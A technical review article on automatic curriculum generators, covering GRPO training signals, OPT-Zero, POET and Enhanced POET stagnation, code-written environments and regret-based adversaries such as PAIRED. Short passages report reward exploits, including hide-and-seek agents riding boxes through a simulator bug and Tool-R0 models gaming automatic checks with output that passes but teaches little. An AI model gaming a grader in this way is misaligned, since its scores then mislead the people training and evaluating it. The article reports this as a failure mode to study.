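# Stagnation, degeneracy and exploit-seeking in automatic curriculum generators

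## How a program writes its own training tasks, and three ways this fails

An automatic curriculum generator is a program, called the teacher, that makes or picks training tasks for another program, called the learner, and adjusts them as the learner improves. The idea grew out of curriculum learning, the practice of giving a machine-learning system easy examples before hard ones, but a generator doesn't need a person to rank the examples. Generators have built mazes for simulated agents and rough terrain for simulated walking robots. More recently, language models have written mathematics and programming problems for themselves to train on.

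Most automatic curriculum generators rely on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The learner has a policy, usually a neural network, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. It acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a run through a maze that ends at the exit or the time limit. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm changes the policy to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. When the learner is a language model, an episode is usually one attempt at one problem, and the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

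### Why automate the curriculum

A learner eventually exhausts what a hand-made task can teach. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes et al., 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go in which the player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge, and once a learner finds it, further practice teaches nothing. Researchers can always build another environment, but the work resembles designing video games, and the paper calls the resulting bottleneck "the problem problem".

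Sampling tasks at random is the obvious alternative, and it takes little computation. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang's 2023 doctoral thesis, treats it as a baseline that is often strong. It becomes less effective as the space of possible tasks grows, because the tasks that would help a particular learner at a particular moment become a tiny share of the total.

Language models have too few good problems with known answers to train on. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for having a model write its own: high-quality human examples are scarce, and a system that one day surpassed people might learn little from the tasks people set. The scarcity already exists. The second reason is conjecture, but a milder version of it applies even without superhuman systems. A training set's difficulty stays fixed while the model improves, so a set that was too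 hard last year can be too easy this year.

### Once round the loop

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OPT-Zero, a system in which all the usual parts are easy to see. OPT-Zero trains a language model to turn a practical decision, such as how to plan a supply chain, into equations and code that standard optimisation software can solve. The same model is both teacher and learner.

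The loop starts from an encoding, which is the numbers, network or code from which the system builds a task. The encoding determines which tasks are possible. For a maze, it might be the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. In OPT-Zero, it is a linear or integer optimisation problem with a description in ordinary language, so the system can't pose a nonlinear problem however long it trains.

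The teacher then proposes tasks. In OPT-Zero, the model writes a description, the matching equations and a program to solve them. Its prompt includes a changing selection of earlier problems, which discourages the model from settling on one template.

The proposals then go through a gate, a check that determines which ones enter the training pool. OPT-Zero uses external optimisation software to solve the equations and discards any problem without a definite best answer. The model, as the learner, then attempts each remaining problem several times. OPT-Zero discards problems the model always or never solves, and limits how many can share the same structure, such as the same number of variables and constraints.

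The learner trains on the remaining problems. It is given only each problem's description in words, and its answer counts as correct if it is within about 1% of the value the outside software computed. Four-fifths of each training batch comes from the newest problems and the rest from a store of older ones, whose difficulty the system re-estimates during training.

Finally, the learner's results determine which problem structure earns the teacher reward in the next round. The target comes from problems of medium difficulty, which the learner solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, so it changes as the learner improves.

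After 15 rounds, the trained eight-billion-parameter model averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for the standard Qwen3 model of the same size. When Jiang and colleagues trained the learner but not the teacher, the average fell to 75.1%. Removing the store of earlier problems lowered it to 72.9%. So the loop can work, and a good part of the gain depends on the choice of tasks.

### Why a task must be neither mastered nor hopeless

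A task's solve rate is the fraction of the current learner's attempts that succeed. OPT-Zero discards tasks with a solve rate of 0 or 1.

Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at each of three problems and gets none right on the first, four on the second and all eight on the third. Many current training methods judge an attempt only against the other attempts at the same problem. The standard version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It gives each attempt a score called the advantage:

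advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With four successes in eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. With no successes, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model does not change. The same happens with eight successes, because every reward equals the mean of 1. The model therefore learns from only eight of the 24 attempts.

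Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how the strength of the signal varies in between. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and its size is scaled by the factor √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. With eight attempts, this factor is 0 for no successes, about 0.33 for one, 0.5 for four, and 0 again for eight. Some variants skip the division by the standard deviation, which squares the factor to give *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the observed solve rate. Teachers in other systems use the same product, called learnability, to measure how much a student can learn from a task.

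A problem can also give no training signal by chance. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about two times in three. Bay and Yearick applied this calculation to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using records of 64 attempts at each problem by the model Llama-3.1-8B. That model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the groups would carry no signal. These figures describe a single model at one point in time, but the share of groups without signal tends to grow with training. In a small simulation Bay and Yearick ran with 6,000 artificial problems, it rose steadily as the learner mastered them.

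*DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and its academic partners, records the same drift in a full-scale run, where the model answered a growing share of problems correctly every time. To fix this, the team kept drawing problems until the batch held only those with both correct and incorrect answers. This change, the last of several, raised the score on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever the cause.

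The zero is specific to methods that compare attempts within a group and to rewards that are all or nothing. A walking robot rewarded for distance can learn from ten falls at different distances, and OPT-Zero gives partial credit for a wrong answer that passes some of its checks. Even so, a teacher that keeps setting tasks that are already mastered or hopeless is at best wasting most of the learner's time.

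### Mazes, problem sets and rivals

Most generators in the literature belong to one of two families. Environment generators build worlds for game-like or robotic agents. Each world, such as a maze or obstacle course, is called a level. Some systems evolve their levels by small random changes, as POET did with obstacle courses in 2019, and others train a neural network to lay them out. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) set the usual aim for this family, which is to produce levels that are "challenging but *feasible*" and that grow more complex as the learner improves. Its method, PAIRED, rewards the teacher for an estimate of regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's own. The designer of such a system has to specify only the space of levels the teacher can draw from, not the tasks the agent will finally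 have to perform.

In the other family, a language model called the proposer writes problems and one called the solver answers them. Often both are the same model with different prompts. In Zhao and colleagues' system, each task consists of a short Python program, an input and an output, and the solver must supply whichever of the three is hidden. Running the code checks whether the task is valid and whether the answer is right. The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always or never gets the task right, and otherwise 1 minus the solve rate. This reward is highest for tasks that are barely solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

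This second family is called self-play, a term from games, where a program practises against copies of itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, broadens the definition to any training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents.

In the older, game-playing sense, no teacher is needed. Each competitor is the other's task, so whenever one improves, the other faces a harder problem. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, and neither was rewarded for using the boxes and ramps around them. After roughly 25 million episodes,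 the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million after that, the hiders were locking the ramps away beforehand. Nobody had set these skills as exercises, but the curriculum still depended on the designers' choices. When they varied the playing area less from game to game, fewer of these stages appeared.

### Stagnation, degeneracy and exploits

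An autocurriculum can also stagnate, meaning that it keeps running but no longer produces tasks from which the learner improves. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. One player settles on rock, so the other learns paper, so the first learns scissors, and soon both are back at the start. Both players keep adapting, but neither gets better. The problem is in the supply of tasks, that is, the encoding and the teacher's search through it. In language models, stagnation is often less obvious. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes proposers that drift back to material the solver has already mastered, so that pass rates look excellent while the gains shrink. In the experiments of *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), stagnation set in early, and standard measures of variety in the wording did not detect it.

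Degeneracy occurs when the teacher's tasks score well on its own objective but are impossible, trivial, repetitive, contrived or wrong. The fault lies in what the teacher is rewarded for and in the gate that should catch such tasks. For example, a teacher that earns reward whenever the learner fails can wall off the exit of every maze. Jiang points out that proposing only impossible levels is a valid solution to the problem such a teacher has been set.

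An exploit is behaviour that earns reward through an error in the simulator, the rules or the grader, so it can occur even when the tasks are sound. The seekers in hide-and-seek eventually learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent push itself even when its feet were off the ground.

Chen and colleagues attribute the characteristic failures of self-improving language models to weak evaluators, by which they mean whatever turns an answer or other product into a score. That seems right for exploits, but it fits the other two failures only if "evaluator" also covers the teacher's judgement of its own tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, the curriculum goes in circles even though the referee scores every game correctly. In the walled-off maze, the grader correctly records that the learner failed to get out, but the teacher wrongly treats that failure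 as a sign that the task is useful.

One system can have all three failures at once. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains language models to use software tools on problems they write themselves, reports that its smaller models often stop improving within a few rounds. It also reports rare cases in which a model games the reward with output that passes the automatic checks but gives the solver poor material to learn from, which makes the output both an exploit and a degenerate task. It is hard to identify the cause of stagnation from scores alone, because different causes can produce the same flat curve. Yu and colleagues repeatedly trained a small mathematics model on answers it had labelled itself, and its average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds and then levelled off. They suspect that errors had built up in the labels, but a shortage of fresh problems could have had the same effect.

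## Running out of new environments: POET and the limits of an encoding

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, is a well-documented case of stagnation. Uber's AI laboratory introduced it in 2019. It creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and trains agents to cross them. "Open-ended" refers to the hope that such a process could keep producing new challenges indefinitely. A year later, much the same team showed that the original program stalls about a third of the way through a long run, and concluded that the generator had run short of new things to build.

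### How POET makes and fills its courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (POET; Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) pairs each obstacle course with an agent, a small neural network that uses 24 sensor readings to control a robot's four leg joints. A run starts with one pair, a flat course and an untrained agent. The robot gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its joints, and loses 100 if it falls. An agent solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

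POET encodes each course with a few hand-picked parameters, which set the range of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. To make a new course, it copies an existing one and randomly raises or lowers some of these values. The change is 0.4 for a limit on gap width, for example, and 0.2 for a limit on stump height. A course can be copied this way only once its own agent scores 200 or more on it, so POET copies only courses that an agent has nearly mastered.

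Many mutations produce courses that are impossibly hard or trivial, so POET filters them with a test called the minimal criterion. It runs an agent on each new course and keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. A score of 230 counts as a solution, so POET keeps some courses that the agent can already solve. Because the test depends on the agents' current abilities, it can reject a course as too hard early in a run and accept the same course later.

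POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty. Let *e*(*E*) be the list of numbers that encodes course *E*, and let *E*₁ to *E*₅ be the five other courses, active or archived, whose lists are closest to it. The novelty of *E* is its average distance from those five:

*N*(*E*) = (1/5) × Σ ‖*e*(*E*) − *e*(*E*ⱼ)‖, summed over *j* = 1 to 5

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. POET admits the highest-ranked courses up to a fixed number per round. When the population exceeds its limit (20 in the main experiments), the oldest courses move to an archive. Agents no longer train on them, but they still count in the novelty calculation, which makes POET less likely to generate them again.

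Meanwhile, each agent practises on its own course. POET trains the agent with evolution strategies, testing 512 slightly altered copies of its network at every step and shifting the network towards the alterations that scored well.

At regular intervals, POET also tests whether an agent from one course would do better on another. If it beats the agent already there, a copy of it takes over. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. Its copy on a neighbouring course with small stumps had to learn to stand up, and POET later transferred that upright agent back to the flat course. After further training there, the upright agent scored 349, while the kneeling agent scored 309 with the same further training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class, which combine wide gaps, high stumps and very rough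 ground.

The resulting curriculum taught skills that direct training did not. On three courses that POET had created and solved, agents trained from scratch with the same method never scored above 40, because they learned to avoid the penalty for falling by stopping before the first dangerous obstacle. But the 2019 paper already noted that every number in the encoding had a maximum, so the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty, and that the robot's body never changed.

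### A count that stops rising

It is hard to measure when such a system has stopped producing new environments, because there is no final task on which to score it. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) proposed a running total called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts only if it passes the minimal criterion when measured against all the agents the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and the system eventually solves it. This excludes courses that an old agent already finds easy and courses that no agent ever crosses.

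The team ran the original and an enhanced version for 60,000 iterations, which takes about 12 days on 750 processor cores. POET tries to create courses every 150 iterations, so a run of this length includes about 400 rounds of course creation. The two totals rose together at first, but the original's flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's total kept rising almost linearly to the end, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Both curves are medians of five runs.

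Wang and colleagues blame the plateau on the original encoding, which allows only a few kinds of obstacle, all with regular shapes. Once a run has tried the useful combinations, the remaining environments are either similar to ones an earlier agent can cross or impossible for the robot to cross.

The original novelty measure could not detect this, because it used the same hand-picked numbers that encoded the course. Any change in those numbers registered as novelty, whether or not the robot had to move differently. Raising the gap limit by 0.4 counted as twice as large a change as raising the stump limit by 0.2, only because of the units. The measure also ranked candidates without requiring a minimum level of novelty, so POET could keep admitting the most novel course in a batch even when all of the courses were familiar.

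### Courses drawn by a network, novelty judged by the agents

The enhanced version replaces the list of numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that takes a horizontal position as input and gives the height of the ground there. Running it from one end of the course to the other draws the landscape. Early in a run, the network has no hidden units and draws flat or sloping ground. An evolutionary method called NEAT then adds units and connections, and the terrain becomes more intricate. Because the network can keep growing, it can in theory draw any landscape that has a single height at each position, at any resolution. It cannot draw overhangs or moving terrain.

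This encoding needed a new measure of novelty because networks with different structures have no matching lists of numbers to subtract. The new measure, PATA-EC, compares courses by how the agents perform on them. POET runs every active and archived agent on a course and limits very low and very high scores to fixed bounds, because clear failures and easy successes provide little information. It then replaces the scores with ranks, scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the distance between their lists of ranks.

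Suppose one of three agents walks with a leg raised. On flat ground this wastes energy, so that agent comes last and the ranks are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A second flat course gives the same ranks, so its distance from the first is zero. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg helps, and the ranks become 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Its distance from either flat course is about 1.2. A course therefore counts as new when it changes how the agents rank, and the calculation needs no information about stumps or gaps.

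The more general measure, PATA-EC, needed about 82% more computation than the hand-made one to reach the same variety and difficulty on the old encoding. A stricter transfer rule offset part of this increase. It required a visiting agent to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a trial training step. When tested separately on the old system, the rule cut computation by about 20% and reduced the share of residents replaced from 50% to 22%, which suggests that many of the earlier transfers had resulted from lucky scores.

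The two ANNECS curves come from runs that differ in encoding, novelty measure and transfer rule, so comparing them cannot show which change removed the plateau. In separate tests on the old encoding, neither PATA-EC nor the stricter transfer rule produced more varied or more difficult courses than before. The new encoding is therefore the most likely cause, although it was usable only with PATA-EC.

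### Harder courses or no courses left

The enhanced version's growth may have slowed after 30,000 iterations because each course takes longer to learn, or because POET is finding fewer courses worth admitting. Extra computation would restore the pace if the courses are only harder, but it would not help if the space of possible courses is exhausted.

Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. As courses get harder, agents need more training to reach the score at which a course can have offspring, and new courses kept passing the gate. They did not publish the measurements behind this, but figures from the 2019 experiments fit it. The original POET took an average of 638 iterations to solve a course in its easiest "challenging" class, 1,180 in the middle class and 2,178 in the hardest. If courses kept getting harder in this way, the count would rise more slowly even if the supply of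 new courses never shrank.

ANNECS alone cannot distinguish harder tasks from an exhausted space, because it counts only courses that are both admitted and solved. Plotting the share of candidates that pass the gate alongside the time agents take to solve the admitted ones would help. Longer solving times with a steady pass rate would suggest harder tasks, while a pass rate that kept falling however long the agents trained would suggest an exhausted space.

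Wang and colleagues write that in such a simple world, there will probably be a time when no new obstacle courses remain that their agent could physically cross, and the curve might then go flat. They attribute this limit to the obstacle courses and say that the algorithm itself "is arguably unbounded".

### Is only the domain finite?

This claim has some merit. With PATA-EC, nothing in POET's loop refers to obstacle courses or a final goal, and the loop has no stopping rule. A richer encoding did let POET keep producing new environments for longer. But a run of 60,000 iterations, using an encoding that must eventually run out of new environments, cannot show whether the algorithm has no limits of its own or just hasn't reached them yet. The loop also depends on agents that can keep learning, and in both versions of POET every agent had the same body and network size.

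*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the agents' fixed network could be causing the stagnation. It used NEAT, which Enhanced POET already uses to grow its courses, to grow the agents' networks too. It compared these agents with Enhanced POET running two fixed networks, one with two layers of 20 units and the other with two layers of 40. The smaller network did much worse and never solved as many as 80 courses. The larger one kept up with the growing networks at first, but its ANNECS growth slowed after about 13,000 iterations, while the best version with growing networks continued at a steady rate. Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed agents eventually lack the capacity for harder courses, and that a bigger network only delays the stagnation.

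The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to. The agents that kept improving generally had fewer units than the others, so size alone can't explain their advantage. They also used a different training method and a different transfer rule, one that replaced only part of a course's population of agents. A second version, which replaced the whole population, added units much faster, but its progress slowed slightly. The comparison between the two fixed networks is cleaner evidence that capacity matters, because they differ only in size.

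The slowdown also conflicts with the 2020 result, in which Enhanced POET used the same pair of 40-unit layers and showed no comparable slowdown at 13,000 iterations. Nasir and colleagues had halved the number of active courses from 40 to 20 to save computation, which may have left fewer useful agents to transfer. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only two runs of each method. Still, the experiment shows that an "unbounded" loop can slow down early on the same kind of CPPN courses, so progress depends on more than the richness of the encoding.

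The robot's body also limits which courses it can solve, since a robot with short legs cannot cross a wide enough gap however long it trains. In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) let POET evolve the width and height of the robot's four leg segments along with its network. Body and network are hard to evolve together because a network tuned to one pair of legs usually fails with another, so evolution tends to settle on a body too soon. Over ten runs of each method, the agents in POET kept more varied bodies than agents trained on flat ground or on a hand-made rotation of obstacles. The body was still a limit, though a looser one, because each leg segment could vary by at most 75% from its original size. Stensby and colleagues measured the variety of bodies rather than ANNECS, so their result does not show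 whether evolving the body would let POET keep producing new courses for longer.

In Enhanced POET, the agents' abilities limit which environments can count as novel. PATA-EC treats a challenge as new only if it changes the agents' ranking. If every agent falls at the first obstacle on two quite different impossible courses, all the scores are at the lower bound and PATA-EC cannot distinguish the courses. The measurement also takes more computation as a run goes on, because a growing archive of agents has to try each new course.

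So the algorithm is unbounded only in that no rule makes it stop. To keep producing useful courses, it would also need bodies and networks that can improve without limit, and unlimited computing power.

### Environments written as code

The 2020 paper ends with the prospect of an unbounded domain. Computer code is an obvious candidate, because a general-purpose programming language can describe any environment that a computer can simulate. Researchers call an encoding that can express every possible learning environment "Darwin complete".

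*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) takes this route. Its team included Jeff Clune, one of POET's designers. A language model describes a task in words, then writes Python code for the task's world, rewards and success test. One task asks a small wheeled robot to cross a bridge with moving segments, which POET's encodings could not have expressed. The system keeps an archive of tasks the robots have learned or failed, and uses similar earlier tasks as starting points for new ones. It also uses a language model to judge whether each proposed task is interestingly different from earlier ones. A modified count, ANNECS-OMNI, adds that judgement as a third condition.

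The count rose throughout the five runs with training, and Faldor and colleagues report no stagnation "for as long as we could afford to run it". But those runs were short. In the one they describe in detail, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting. The original POET went through more than 130 rounds of invention before its count flattened. A longer run of 200 iterations produced a wide range of tasks, but the team trained no robots in it and assumed that every task could be solved. It shows that the language model could keep proposing different tasks, but not that a learner could keep learning them. The count of solved tasks is also uncertain, since 50 human participants agreed with the automatic success test only 72.7% of the time.

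Even this encoding was not Darwin complete. The code had to run in one physics simulator, PyBullet, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that this limited what the system could create. They add that a generator able to create every possible environment could spend forever on trivial or redundant ones, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. A richer encoding makes a generator less likely to run out of new environments, but it also makes the useful ones harder to find.

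*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) tests how much of the benefit comes from the encoding and how much from the search. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully trained agents for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. A language model wrote code for practice levels that could change the agent's starting equipment, the layout of the world, the rules of combat and the goal. Rival curriculum methods could choose only among random terrain layouts. After two billion steps, agents trained on the code-written levels averaged a score of 48.55 on unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, which used no curriculum.

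When the language model could choose only the goal of each level, the average fell to 42.82, so most of the gain depended on reshaping the world. But the full encoding gave no benefit without information about the learner. When Mitsides and colleagues stopped giving the language model earlier levels and the agent's results, the score was 41.12, slightly below training with no curriculum.

The agents' average success rate on the practice levels stayed near 50% throughout the plotted part of the run. This shows that the levels kept pace with the agents' ability, but not that they stayed new, since a generator could hold the same rate by making small changes to one kind of fight. The levels also ran on Craftax's fixed game engine, which, as Mitsides and colleagues concede, "bounds the scope of invention".

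*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of variety. One language model writes complete environments as Python programs and learns to act in them. The environments are puzzles and games in one set of experiments and simulated software tools in another. The main games run lasted 400 steps, with a new set of 24 environments every four steps, or about 2,400 in all.

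Liu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains, and divided it by the size of the collection. A result of 1 would mean that no two environments were alike. The result was 0.68 when the model received outside documents, such as web pages and science textbooks, as inspiration. Without them it was 0.04, as if a hundred programs contained only about four different ideas. Python was just as expressive in both cases, so the limit was the range of ideas the model could produce on its own. Language models show the same failure when they write ordinary problems.

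The documents provided variety but not the right difficulty. A version that used the documents without training the model as a designer or giving it a memory of past environments scored 0.70 for variety. In the full system, the share of environments in the useful range, where the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time, rose during the run to roughly a third. That rise is encouraging, since POET's original supply of new environments ran out, but even late in the run about two-thirds of the environments were outside the useful range.

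The Vendi score measures how different the environments are from one another, but not whether the agent has to learn anything new to succeed in them, which is what ANNECS was designed to measure. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, under which an environment is open-ended only if an agent can keep acquiring useful information that sustains its improvement. Neither an endless supply of differently shaped hills nor a varied collection of programs is enough to meet that standard.

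### Worlds generated by a learned model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. Using one as the encoding removes the need to program the environment, but an agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recorded data and used an automatic curriculum to select among the worlds it generated. Agents trained only in these imagined worlds performed well in actual, unseen test environments, including variations absent from the recordings.

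*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) did something similar at larger scale with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates photorealistic worlds. The agent practised tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the language model Gemini scored its attempts from 0 to 100. Scores improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. The practice tasks were all in urban settings, but the agent also improved on most of the test tasks, which were in natural landscapes.

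Both experiments measured transfer, and their results are evidence that generated worlds can teach skills useful elsewhere. They do not show how long a generator can keep supplying worlds that teach the agent something new. In the Genie 3 experiment, the team chose the set of worlds beforehand and trained the agent on it repeatedly, so the result would have been the same even if the model could not have produced another world worth training in.

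## Adversaries that build impossible levels

POET changes its courses at random and uses a gate to discard the impossible ones. In other systems, the teacher learns by trial and error, so its reward determines what it builds. The most obvious choice is to reward the teacher when the learner fails. Researchers call this minimax training, because the teacher is trained to minimise the score that the learner is trained to maximise.

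In the maze experiments of *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, an agent that reaches the goal in *M* steps earns 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*, where *T* is the time limit, and an agent that never reaches it earns 0. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, a teacher trying to minimize the learner's score can't do better than a maze with a walled-off goal. Unlike a hard but solvable maze, it keeps its value to the teacher however much the learner improves, but it gives the learner no training signal.

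Designers can limit the teacher's power by hand, but then they have to know where to set the limit. The same team tested this on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an adversary that applied extra force to its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's own until it matched the robot's. At full strength, the minimax adversary could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

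### Disengagement in coevolution

Researchers in evolutionary computing ran into a similar problem much earlier. In 1990, Hillis evolved sorting networks, which put a list in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons, alongside a second population of lists that scored well by being hard to sort. The networks improved significantly, but later researchers found that pairs of competing populations often stop making progress. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) reviews these failures, using the field's terms "hosts" for the solvers (learners) and "parasites" for the tests (teachers).

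Disengagement is a failure in which one population beats the other so thoroughly that all the winners have the same score and so do all the losers. Evolution then can't select better individuals over worse ones, so both populations drift at random. Watson and Pollack demonstrated this in 2001 with a game in which the larger of two numbers wins.

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) explains how the parasites' own success leads to a population that wins every contest. Suppose most parasites already beat most hosts. The few that sometimes lose are useful because they reveal which hosts are better. But losing lowers their fitness, the score that determines how many offspring they have, so the next generation contains fewer of them, and eventually none are left.

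A maze with a walled-off goal is a more severe case than disengagement, because a disengaged host population can still recover if a lucky mutation produces a host that wins, while no learner can ever reach the goal.

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to stop rewarding total victory. They took the idea from biology, where a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly may not survive long enough to reproduce. Let *x* be a parasite's wins as a fraction of the wins of the best parasite in its generation. Its fitness is then

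*f*(*x*, λ) = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²

where λ, the virulence, is between 0.5 and 1. Fitness is highest when *x* equals λ. At λ = 1, the most successful parasite has the most offspring, as in the standard method. At λ = 0.75, a parasite with three-quarters as many wins as the best has a fitness of 1, while the best parasite itself has only 0.89. At λ = 0.5, the formula becomes 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the best parasite has a fitness of 0. If the best parasite wins every contest, this is exactly four times the learnability score that later curriculum generators use.

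Cartlidge and Bullock tested the rule in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003) on two populations, hosts and parasites, each made up of 25 100-bit strings. Each string met five random opponents, and the string with more ones won the contest. Mutation favoured the parasites, because a changed bit became a one 75% of the time in parasites and 50% of the time in hosts. In a typical run with λ = 1, the populations disengaged from about generation 250 to generation 500 and drifted back towards the averages that mutation alone would produce, 75 ones for parasites and 50 for hosts. They then repeated the run with the same random numbers but lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250. This time the populations stayed engaged, and both reached higher levels.

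The rule can help to prevent disengagement but can't end it, because if every parasite already beats every host, *x* is 1 for all the parasites and their fitness is still equal. If λ is too low, the populations stay engaged but settle at a mediocre level because the parasites are under too little pressure to improve. The best value depends on the size of the parasites' advantage, which can change during a run. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a later version that handles this by adjusting λ in every generation to keep the parasites' average score near 0.56.

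A parasite's win rate also can't show whether the hosts could have avoided losing. Ficici and Pollack tried to address this in 1998 by adding a third population. They rewarded tests that were easy for a "friendly" group of hosts and hard for a "hostile" group, so a test that nobody could pass earned nothing. Cartlidge considered the method too complicated, but PAIRED later used much the same arrangement.

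### Rewarding the gap between two agents

PAIRED, the method introduced in 2020, has three learning agents. The protagonist is the learner that the designers want to train. A second agent, the antagonist, attempts the same levels, and a level builder chooses where to put the walls, the start and the goal. The builder's reward is the difference between the two agents' scores:

regret(θ) = *U*(antagonist, θ) − *U*(protagonist, θ)

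Here θ is the level and *U* is the score on it. The antagonist stands in for the best possible policy, which is unknown. Both agents score 0 in a sealed maze, so the builder gets no reward for making one.

Suppose a builder can choose among three levels, with a limit of 250 steps and the scoring rule above. The learner crosses an open room in 50 steps, although 25 would be enough. In a winding maze, it reaches the goal in one attempt in four and takes 100 steps, while the best route takes 50. In the third level, walls surround the goal.

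| Level | Learner's average score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Winding maze | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax teacher picks the level with the sealed goal, because the learner scores lowest there. A teacher that maximises regret picks the winding maze. Domain randomisation, which chooses levels at random, would spend a third of the training on the level with the sealed goal.

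Maximising regret also leads the builder to choose easier levels among those the learner can't yet solve. If the learner fails completely in two mazes whose best routes take 25 and 50 steps, the regrets are 0.91 and 0.82, so the builder picks the maze with the shorter route. Once the learner masters that maze, its regret disappears and the builder has to find something harder.

### What holds at equilibrium

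The theory behind PAIRED describes a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so its regret on the chosen level can't be above zero. The builder could have chosen any other level, so the regret can't be above zero on those either. At equilibrium, then, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level the builder can make, though this is an easy standard to meet if the antagonist is weak.

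A stronger result holds if the builder and the antagonist also coordinate on their best joint response to the protagonist. The protagonist then follows the minimax regret policy, which makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible.

A small example from the PAIRED paper shows why minimax regret is a better aim than minimax training. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Minimax training compares only their worst scores, so it selects the first policy, which always fails. Minimax regret selects the second, because its worst regret is 1 and the first policy's is 100.

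Choosing the policy with the highest average score over random levels can also favor one that fails some of them. Suppose there are five levels and a score of at least 75 counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. These five have a higher average, 80, but their worst regret is 100, compared with 25 for the policy that always succeeds.

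More generally, if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, and the gap between the lowest-scoring success and the highest-scoring failure is wider than the range of scores within either group, then the minimax regret policy also succeeds on every solvable level. But these results assume that training reaches the equilibrium, and nothing guarantees that it will when three neural networks are learning at once.

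### The maze experiments

The PAIRED team tested the method in a maze with 169 free squares. The builder placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The agents could see only the 5-by-5 area in front of them, so they had to explore.

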